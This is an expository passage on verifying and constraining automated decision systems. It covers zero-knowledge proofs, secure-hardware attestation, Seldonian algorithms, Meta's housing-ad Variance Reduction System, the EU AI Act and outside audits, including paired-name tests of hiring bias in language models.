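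Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed *FairProof* for individual decisions by simple neural networks. It gives each applicant a certificate stating how similar another person must be to be guaranteed the same result, regardless of sex or race. *OATH*, by Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, instead proves that a model treats groups similarly. It was over 1,300 times faster than an earlier method for neural networks and worked on models with tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns.

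Proofs that a model produced a particular output have since become practical for larger models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues reported doing the same for GPT-2, a much smaller language model, in under 25 seconds. At 15 minutes per proof, an agency that made 2,000 decisions a week would need 500 hours of computing a week, or about three machines running continuously. Most scoring models are far smaller than either language model, so proving time alone is no longer a good reason to reject such proofs for decisions about loans or benefits.

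These proofs still depend on the software that produces and checks them. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system for proving that programs ran correctly. Engineers had formally verified parts of that system. The program whose execution is being proved must also be correct. The security firm zkSecurity warns that outsiders see only commitments and apparently meaningless numbers, so if something goes wrong, they may never find out what.

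### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware offers a faster way to show which program made a decision. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

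The program runs at close to its normal speed, because the processor doesn't have to prove each step mathematically. But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from modern secure processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An operator who had a key for signing attestations could make a different program look like the approved one.

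This is a serious weakness when the operator keeps the server in its own building, because the party being inspected then has the access needed for the attack. A server in an independent data centre would be safer. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who owns the computer, so it is the better choice when the operator has a strong motive to cheat and there is time to compute the proof.

### The falling cost of verification

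Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code written for a proof-checking program, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, put its size at about 8,700 lines, which works out to about 435 lines per person-year.

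In 2017, Kroll and colleagues predicted that the cost of verifying software would probably fall sharply over the coming decades. AI has since lowered it quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries and show that each program finishes normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

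Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs are 180 million lines long. Nobody has to read them, because a small, trusted program checks every step. But people still have to examine the statements being proved and the model of the computer that the proofs rely on. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) described in *AlphaProof Code* how Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved that the messaging service Signal's encryption code has important security properties. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

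The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries mainly rule out crashes and memory errors. They apply to particular test programs on a simplified model of a computer, and the libraries may contain other bugs. A lending program could be proved never to crash and still refuse every applicant. Still, similar methods could make it affordable to verify that a lottery program orders applicants correctly, which is a small task compared with verifying an operating system.

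### When the specification is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, warn that a proof can be valid and still establish nothing useful. They give the example of an AI tool that had to translate a deliberately false algebraic statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool added the condition that x must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement never applies, and a computer will accept a proof of it.

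A specification for a decision system can be empty in the same way. Every program satisfies a promise about applicants who are both under 18 and over 65, because no such applicants exist. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which proof-checking software accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning. Someone who understands the law therefore has to read the specification, even if AI writes it and proves that the program satisfies it.

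A specification can also match its author's intent exactly and still be unfair. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, separates whether a system follows its rules from whether they are the right rules. Michigan could have committed to its fraud software's logic tree before launch and proved that the software applied it to everyone accused of fraud. The proofs would have been valid even though most of the accusations were false.

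A proof also does not show that the input data are true. In Michigan, a proof would have confirmed that the software used its averaged earnings figures, but not that anyone had earned those amounts in those weeks. If an employer digitally signed its weekly records, a proof could also show where the figures came from, but the employer could still make a mistake or lie. The visa lottery has the same problem, because a provably fair draw would give a fraudulent entry the same chance as a real one. The Government Accountability Office found widespread fraud in the programme in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog finds pervasive fraud in visa lottery* (2007).

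Some rules are also too vague to write as specifications. Kroll's example is whether someone gave "informed" consent to the use of their data, which depends on the circumstances. Lawmakers may leave such terms vague because they can't agree on anything more precise. A court or regulator has to judge individual cases afterwards, and the commitments and proofs give it reliable records of what happened.

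### Use by public bodies

No public agency appears to have adopted the full scheme for decisions about individuals. The closest example is Swiss Post's internet voting system, which several Swiss cantons have used since 2023. It produces zero-knowledge proofs that the servers shuffled and decrypted the votes correctly. These methods suit elections well because the counting rule is simple and public, and each vote has to stay secret.

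The visa lottery has the same advantages, but the State Department is no longer running it. The department suspended all diversity visas in September 2026 to review its screening procedures, according to *US halts diversity immigrant visa issuance worldwide* (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also failed to open registration for the 2027 lottery. Cryptography can show whether a draw followed its rules, but only a court or Congress can make the department hold one. In October, a federal court ordered the department to open registration, but an appeals court put the order on hold (Rahman, *Green card update*, 2026). A would-be applicant filed a new lawsuit on November 1.

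## Building limits on outcomes into the system

A design constraint is a limit on behaviour or outcomes that designers build into a system before anyone uses it. Either the system can't take the forbidden action, or the operator doesn't release the system until it meets the limit. When a test finds a violation, by contrast, somebody still has to decide whether to act on the result. Michigan's software needed a constraint to protect people from false accusations, because even a valid proof that it applied its logic tree to everyone wouldn't have protected them.

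### Rules that block an action

The simplest constraints are ordinary lines of code. For example, a benefits agency could program its collection system never to seize a tax refund unless the case file contains a judge's ruling.

For example, the settlement in *United States v. Meta Platforms*, as summarized by the U.S. Department of Justice, bars Facebook's owner, Meta, from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly describes or relates to characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race, sex or disability. A landlord who wants to exclude women therefore has no targeting option for doing so.

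This kind of rule works only for actions that someone can describe in advance. Even if the landlord chooses a neutral audience, Meta's software selects which members of that audience see the advertisement. It may show the advertisement mostly to men, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to, because it learned from data which users were likely to click.

### Limits on learned rules

Kroll and colleagues call it naive to constrain a learned rule by removing sensitive information, such as race, from the data, because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal the same information. Removing it can also make a system less fair. They give the example of a social network that looks for fake profiles by checking for unusual names. Such names are rare among most of its users but common in some Native American cultures, so the system would wrongly flag members of those cultures more often. It could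 avoid this if it had data on which culture a name came from.

In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed a different constraint, that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. Designers first choose a numerical measure of how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. The difference between those people's chances of an outcome can't exceed that number. If two loan applicants differ by 0.05, for example, their chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. Choosing the measure is difficult because someone has to decide which differences between people ought to matter.

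Designers can also change the training data, for instance by adding examples from a group that the data underrepresents. Or they can change what the learning program tries to minimise:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ determines how much accuracy the program will give up to reduce the gap. If reducing the gap by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the error, the program will make that change only if λ is greater than 0.2. But a designer who wants a gap of at most 0.05 has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. Even then, a model that meets the limit on the training data may exceed it with new applicants.

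### How a Seldonian algorithm works

Seldonian algorithms let designers state the limit directly. Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced them in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) and named them after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a user can simply require that the probability of causing harm be at most 5%, and the algorithm returns a model only if there is enough evidence that it meets the requirement. The process has five steps:

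1. The user defines a measure of harm and the highest acceptable level.
2. The user chooses δ, the tolerated probability that the algorithm will return a model that exceeds this level.
3. The algorithm divides the data into two parts.
4. It uses the first part to find an accurate model that seems likely to meet the limit.
5. It tests that model on the second part and calculates an upper bound on the harm. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

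The separate test data matter because a model can fit its training data so closely that it looks safer there than it is.

The guarantee has a short mathematical form. Let g be the harm minus the acceptable level, so that a model meets the limit when g is zero or less. If the algorithm returns model θ, then:

probability that g(θ) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ

Refusing to return a model counts as meeting the limit, so *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee by always refusing. A useful algorithm must also be consistent, which means that if an acceptable model exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the data grow.

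### A limit on wrongful rejections

Suppose a lender wants a model that rejects at most 10% of the people who would repay a loan, and tolerates a 5% chance that the algorithm will return a model that breaks this limit. It tests a candidate model on past borrowers who repaid, and finds that the model would have rejected 7% of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives an upper bound on the true rate:

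upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of test cases, and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 cases:

0.07 + √(2.996/2,000) = 0.109

The bound is above 0.10, so the algorithm refuses to return the model. With 2,000 cases and the same observed rate:

0.07 + √(2.996/4,000) = 0.097

The algorithm now returns the model. It would need at least 1,665 cases to accept an observed rate of 7%, and about 15,000 to accept a rate of 9%.

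Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound because it holds for any pattern of harm between 0 and 1. A common approximation based on the bell curve gives an upper bound of 0.083 for the first test, so the model would have passed with 1,000 cases. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. These algorithms need less data, but their guarantees hold only approximately.

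The lender must also resist retesting. After a refusal, its engineers might adjust the model and try again on the same test data until something passes. If they tried 20 models that all broke the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The test data are also limited to people the lender approved in the past. If it rejected most applicants without permanent jobs, the test provides little evidence of how the new model would treat them. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a system occasionally accept, at random, people it would otherwise reject and record how they do. Some would default, but the lender would learn how many of its rejections were mistakes.

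A refusal can also cause harm. If the lender's staff wrongly reject 12% of good applicants, leaving the decisions to them because the model's upper bound is 0.109 probably means more people are wrongly rejected than if the model were used. A limit on a new system therefore makes most sense when the performance of whatever it would replace is measured too.

### Experiments and later uses

In one of the original experiments, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university from their entrance exams. Standard methods made errors that favoured men on average, while the Seldonian versions kept the difference between the sexes within a chosen limit. In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes and was required not to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. These experiments showed that the method could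 produce useful models, but they used past records and a simulator rather than real decisions.

An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), describes related algorithms for digital marketing and for machines that must avoid dangerous states. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* extends the approach to effects that appear only later. For instance, approving a loan may look favourable at first but leave the borrower worse off if they can't repay it.

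The approach is still mainly a subject of research, and public examples of lenders or agencies using it are hard to find. One practical obstacle, according to *Conformal Policy Control*, is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a model it produces but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. Most employers lease their hiring tools, so the vendor would have to adopt the method.

### When the guarantee fails

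The calculation assumes that future applicants resemble those in the test data. If layoffs change who applies, the rate of wrongful rejections could rise above the limit even though the model stays the same, so the lender would still need to monitor decisions after release.

A constraint also prevents only the harm that somebody specified. An acceptable overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group, so the lender could set a separate limit for each group. But if 200 of the 2,000 test cases come from one group, the margin for that group is about 0.087, and the model would fail the test even if it wrongly rejected only 2% of them.

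Adding limits also makes the original one harder to meet. If the lender sets five limits and wants at most a 5% chance of breaking any of them, it can allow a 1% chance of breaking each one. The upper bound on the overall rate then rises from 0.097 to 0.104, and the algorithm rejects a model it would have returned with a single limit.

Some limits can't all be met at once, however much data the lender has. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016 that certain reasonable definitions of fairness conflict except in special cases. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from group A would repay, compared with 50 of 100 from group B. In both groups, the lender's model accepts 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. About 95% of the accepted applicants in group A would then repay, but only about 82% of those in group B.

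| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants accepted | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad applicants accepted | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Total accepted out of 100 | 76 | 55 |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

The model makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. But the groups' acceptance rates differ by 21 percentage points (a demographic parity gap of 0.21), and accepted applicants in group B are less likely to repay than those in group A. If the lender equalised the acceptance rates, the error rates would differ. Even a perfect model would accept 80 people from A and 50 from B.

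An algorithm given all these requirements as strict limits would have to return "no solution found". That result would reveal the conflict before the system affects anyone, but people would still have to choose which kind of equality matters most. Kroll and colleagues also warn that equal rates can hide discrimination. A company could encourage only unqualified members of a minority to apply, interview equal shares of minority and majority applicants, and then hire no one from the minority.

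### When a system predicts the wrong thing

A system can meet a sensible-looking limit and still harm people if its designers chose the wrong goal. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. According to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), the algorithm predicted patients' future healthcare costs rather than their medical need. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

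Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the health system usually spends $10,000 a year on one and $7,000 on the other. A model that predicts both sums perfectly will rank the first patient higher. It would still meet a requirement that cost predictions be equally accurate for Black and white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault after the fact, by comparing the scores with patients' health. The remedy was to redesign the system, replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Correcting the fault would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit alone wouldn't have helped later patients, but without it the designers might never have known what to change.

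Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's goal, what alternatives they considered, and why they thought a proxy such as cost represented the real aim. Auditors can ask these questions without access to the model. A designer could answer them before writing any code, and doctors or patients could object if the answers were poor.

### Kim's case for auditing

*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim's reply to Kroll and colleagues, similarly argues that technical tools can't prevent discrimination by themselves because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. A carefully designed system can still learn from biased records or reproduce existing inequality. Designers can't foresee every such effect, so auditing remains essential and may sometimes be the only way to detect one.

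Kroll and colleagues accept much of this. They write that fairness depends on context, that people often have to review it after decisions have been made, and that technologists shouldn't define it in advance for every case. They prefer addressing fairness in a system's design partly because they worry that American law may stop an operator from correcting discrimination once an audit has found it.

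### Two readings of *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The worry comes from a conflict between two kinds of discrimination in American employment law. Disparate treatment means intending to discriminate or formally applying different rules to different groups. Disparate impact means a rule produces unequal results, even if it looks neutral. An employer that corrects a disparate impact by taking race into account may commit disparate treatment.

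The Supreme Court considered this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had tried to design a promotion exam for firefighters that was free of racial bias, but minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The city feared a lawsuit over disparate impact and refused to certify the results, so candidates who had done well weren't promoted. The Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before it takes such race-conscious action.

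Kroll and colleagues infer that an employer can't rely only on audits. If an audit finds that an algorithm has a disparate impact, correcting its results could face the same legal standard as New Haven's decision. They consider it safer to design the algorithm for equal treatment from the start, because the Court said that employers may consider, before using a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity.

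Kim reads the decision more narrowly. In her view, the city's mistake was to take away results from people who had already sat the exam and relied on its rules. The decision doesn't forbid an employer from auditing an algorithm, or from changing it for future applicants if the audit finds bias.

Suppose an employer's audit in June finds that its CV-scoring program disadvantages Black applicants. Replacing the program for applicants in July is like designing a fairer exam before anyone takes it, whereas cancelling job offers made in May because of the recipients' race is much closer to what New Haven did. The Court distinguished between designing a test and discarding its results, which supports Kim's reading, and Kroll and colleagues quote both parts of that distinction. But even on Kim's reading, an employer may find it hard to help applicants the program wrongly rejected in May, which is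 a good reason to test for bias before launch.

Kroll and colleagues note that most of the available techniques for building in fairness need data on characteristics such as race, at least during design, but many rules prevent operators from collecting or using those data. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about their race.

### How Meta adjusts housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System applies a limit that a regulator imposed on the outcomes of a learned system. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who received housing advertisements. It was the federal government's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta settled, paid the maximum civil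 penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the system.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each advertisement, Meta compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is each group's share of all the advertisements recently shown to people in the landlord's chosen audience. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. Meta then calculates what the settlement calls variance, which differs from the usual statistical meaning of the word:

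variance = ½ × sum of the differences between eligible and delivery ratios

Each difference counts as positive. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.50, but men receive 40% of the showings and women 60%, the variance is:

½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10

Meta would have to move 10% of the showings from women to men to match the eligible ratios.

The system makes this correction through the automatic auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees. Each advertisement gets a total value:

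total value = bid × estimated chance of a click or other action + quality score

Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 10, an estimated chance of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.10, for a total value of 0.30. It loses to a rival with a value of 0.35. If too few showings have gone to the user's group, the system might multiply the bid by 1.5. This raises the total value to 0.40, and the housing advertisement wins.

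Meta uses the sex that users report. It doesn't record their race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.

### Targets and verified results

The settlement requires a set percentage of housing advertisements to have a variance of at most 10%, and a lower percentage to have a variance of at most 5%. Meta can therefore run an advertisement that exceeds both limits if enough others comply. This makes the system a weaker constraint than a Seldonian algorithm, which would withhold a model that failed its test.

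The targets rose in three stages during 2023, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). Of the advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, at least 72.2% had to have a racial variance of 10% or less by April, 76.1% by August and 81.0% by December. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024.

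| Characteristic and limit | Target, at least 300 showings | Result | Target, more than 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked the results, calculated the same percentages as Meta. But it used totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so the agreement shows mainly that Meta's arithmetic was correct. Meta also proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent.

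Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and found no bias in how Meta sampled users. It found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, but considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. The calculation excluded some showings, for example because Meta didn't know a user's sex, but too few to change the verdict.

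### What outside researchers found

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's internal data. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which turned the system on. They used non-housing advertisements, such as ones for a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. Each advertisement ran for a day with a budget of $20. There were 36 pairs, covering six advertisements, two characteristics and three audiences.

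The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that used the system. This assumes that the system works as intended, which makes the exact percentages less certain. Still, advertisements for things as different as hair products and golf reached much more similar audiences when the system was on, which is hard to explain unless it was correcting the imbalance.

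The system made delivery fairer, but on average advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the system reduced the gap by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more.

This drawback was avoidable. When the researchers instead divided an advertisement's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. A rule limiting the gap could also require that the total number of showings not fall.

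Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which it had no legal targets to meet, but the system seemed to have much less effect on them. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, Black users received 43 to 44% of showings. When they labelled it as employment or credit, Black users received 55 to 60%, close to the 60 to 65% without any label. This test used only one advertisement, but the difference appeared in all three audiences.

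### How the limit could miss discrimination

Variance under the settlement depends on how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each account for half of the views and the variance could be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting how many different people see the advertisement.

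The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, whether Meta shows it 1,000 times or a million. The researchers examined about 33,000 political advertisements that were shown 1.3 billion times in total. If a platform exempted the 19% shown most often, as the 81% target would allow, it would exempt 79% of all showings. There is no evidence that Meta chose advertisements this way, but Guidehouse's percentages wouldn't show it if Meta had. Separate targets for small and large advertisers would fix this.

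Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race and sex. The Justice Department's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. The system also does not address combinations of characteristics. Suppose half the eligible users are Black and half are women, and Meta shows an ad 50 times to Black men and 50 times to white women. The variance is zero for both race and sex, even though no Black woman has seen the ad.

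These weaknesses come from the choice of limit, so they would remain even if Meta complied perfectly and used zero-knowledge proofs to show that it had applied the agreed formula.

The settlement's term and the court's oversight were due to end on June 27, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of court filings, last updated in November 2025, contained none after January 2023, when the two sides agreed on the targets. There appears to be no public evidence on whether Meta has kept the system running at the same strength since the term ended. In January 2025, Meta replaced its U.S. credit category with a wider one for financial products and services, according to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*. Imana and colleagues report that Meta planned to apply the system to the new category voluntarily.

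### Checks before use under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before the system enters use. High-risk systems include many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The assessment covers areas such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the company can carry out the assessment itself.

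Public bodies and some private users must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, this means identifying the groups affected, assessing the risks, and arranging ways to reduce and remedy harm. The Act encourages users to involve those groups "where appropriate" but doesn't always require it. It sets no numerical limit on unequal outcomes, so a provider must decide what level of risk is acceptable and justify that decision.

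The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Ragnedda and Ruiu report that the EU has postponed them while it completes standards and guidance. The European Commission had proposed final dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

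## Testing systems from outside by using them

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess the systems themselves, so outsiders may want to run their own tests, as Imana and colleagues did on Meta's advertising system. Perel and Elkin-Koren call this kind of testing "black box tinkering" and want researchers and members of the public to do much more of it.

The computer scientist Edward Felten uses "tinkering" to mean people's freedom to study and change the devices they own. Perel and Elkin-Koren extend the idea to systems that belong to someone else, which raises legal problems.

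### How tinkering works

Suppose someone suspects that a video site removes clips because of their music. They could test this in four steps:

1. Make two clips with the same footage, and add a copyrighted song to one of them.
2. Upload both as an ordinary user would.
3. Record what happens to each clip.
4. Repeat the test with other footage, because a single difference could be due to chance.

If the site usually removes the clip with the song and keeps the other, the song is probably the reason.

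Operators choose what to disclose and can often withhold the results of audits they commission. Tinkerers can investigate whatever questions they want and publish what they find, and the operator can't easily treat them differently if their inputs look like everyone else's. But tinkerers don't have the historical records that O'Neil relies on, so they have to gather evidence one test at a time.

### The copyright experiment in Israel

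Perel and Elkin-Koren tried the method on websites that host videos and images. These sites settle far more copyright disputes than courts do. *The New Frontiers Of User Rights* (Elkin-Koren, 2016) counts 687 copyright lawsuits in Israel from 2010 to 2013. In two and a half of those years, Google received 7,091 requests to remove Israeli web pages from its search results.

A copyright owner usually starts by sending a site a takedown notice, a request to remove material. The material may be lawful, for instance under fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. But a site risks legal liability if it ignores a valid notice, so it has a strong incentive to remove any material named in one.

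The researchers made six kinds of video to test how sites handle different material.

| Video | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Extract from a protected video | Whether the site automatically recognises known works |
| The same extract, taken from an existing copy | Whether it also recognises copies |
| Short lawful clip | Whether it removes lawful material |
| Home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a protected song | Whether it allows for fair use |
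| Lawful clip with a copyright symbol | Whether it reacts to the symbol |
| Lawful photos with a copyright symbol and infringing music | Whether it reacts to the music |

They also prepared three images: an infringing one with a copyright symbol, a lawful one with the symbol, and a lawful one without it. In 2013 they took this material to popular Israeli sites and followed it through six steps:

1. They tried to upload each item. If the upload failed, they assumed that the site had filtered it.
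2. They checked regularly whether the uploaded items were still online.
3. After 72 hours, they sent a takedown notice for anything that remained.
4. If the site removed an item, they recorded whether it told the uploader, gave a reason, named the complainant and offered a way to object.
5. They checked whether the removed item stayed offline.
6. After two weeks, they tried to upload it again, to find out whether the site now blocked it.

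The entry in Copyright Evidence gives the main results.

| What the site did | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Some sites also removed lawful material. According to Elkin-Koren, a third of the image sites did so after a complaint, and a quarter of the sites that hosted the toddler video took it down. So whether a lawful video stayed online could depend on which site hosted it. Someone whose picture was removed from an image site would probably receive no explanation.

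The experiment is good evidence that the sites' practices were inconsistent and that some removed lawful material, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for websites in general. A figure of 12.5% could mean one site in eight, in which case one more removal would have doubled it. A failed upload can also have a technical cause, although matched lawful clips help to rule this out. When a site removed something after a notice, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or an employee had made the decision.

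An earlier test, in 2004, found even less resistance to false complaints. Researchers put lawful content on web pages and sent the hosting companies notices asking for its removal. The companies removed it in nearly all cases, according to a review by Erickson and Kretschmer.

### Paired tests of hiring

Economists have long used matched pairs to study discrimination by employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe two influential experiments. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago received 50% more callbacks if they had distinctively white names. In 2022, Patrick Kline and two colleagues reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points across about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. These experiments measure an employer's whole selection process, so they can't separate the effects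 of software from the effects of staff.

Gao and colleagues applied the same method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They used settings designed to make a model give the same answer every time.

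Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. There were 24,024 pairs in all, so the gap was:

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test. If b and c are the numbers of pairs that favour each side, the test calculates:

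(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

A model that ignored names would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black candidates, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant under a stricter test that accounts for the number of models.

| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black rate (percentage points) |
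|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80.

An employer that switched models could therefore reverse the direction of its bias without noticing, and a test of the old model wouldn't show how the new one behaves. But the study tested models on their own, not commercial hiring products, which may use different instructions, remove names before running the model, or combine the model's answer with other scores. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the hiring software company Workday to face claims that its algorithms discriminated by race,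 sex and age. Their experiment didn't test Workday's software, so it can't show whether those claims are true.

### Simulated users, donated data and user-led audits

Some systems respond to what a person has done before, so testers have to create a history as well as an input. They can open an account, give it an age and interests, and use it to watch or click on certain things. In one such test, TikTok showed eating-disorder videos within minutes to accounts set up to look like those of vulnerable users. Because testers control all the activity on these accounts, they can see the effect of age by comparing two accounts that differ only in age. However, real people behave less predictably than testers make these accounts behave.

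Researchers can instead ask real users to donate their data, often through a browser extension that copies what a site shows them. The German research group AlgorithmWatch used this method to study Instagram and reported in 2020 that photos of women in swimwear or underwear were 54% more likely to appear in volunteers' feeds than their share of posts would suggest. Facebook, which owned Instagram, disputed the findings. Donated data shows what people saw, but volunteers may differ from other users, and researchers can't vary one detail at a time to find the cause.

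Ordinary users also start investigations. *User-generated accountability* examines 250 videos in which YouTube creators publicised problems with the platform, including its automated enforcement and alleged discrimination against certain creators. Many creators also acknowledged the platform's good sides, understandably, since their income may depend on it. Creators know from experience what to look for, and their audiences can add more cases. But people who were treated well have little reason to make a video, so a collection of complaints can't show how common a problem is.

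### What outsiders cannot learn

Even a perfectly controlled experiment may not reveal the cause inside the system. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they trained models after 2023, which shifted the bias towards Black and female candidates. That could explain the pattern, but so could other changes to the models or their data, and researchers can't tell which from the answers alone.

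A test also reveals little about inputs that nobody tried. The hiring experiment changed names on applications for entry-level jobs, so it does not show how the same models treat applicants for senior posts or applicants who have a gap in employment because of illness.

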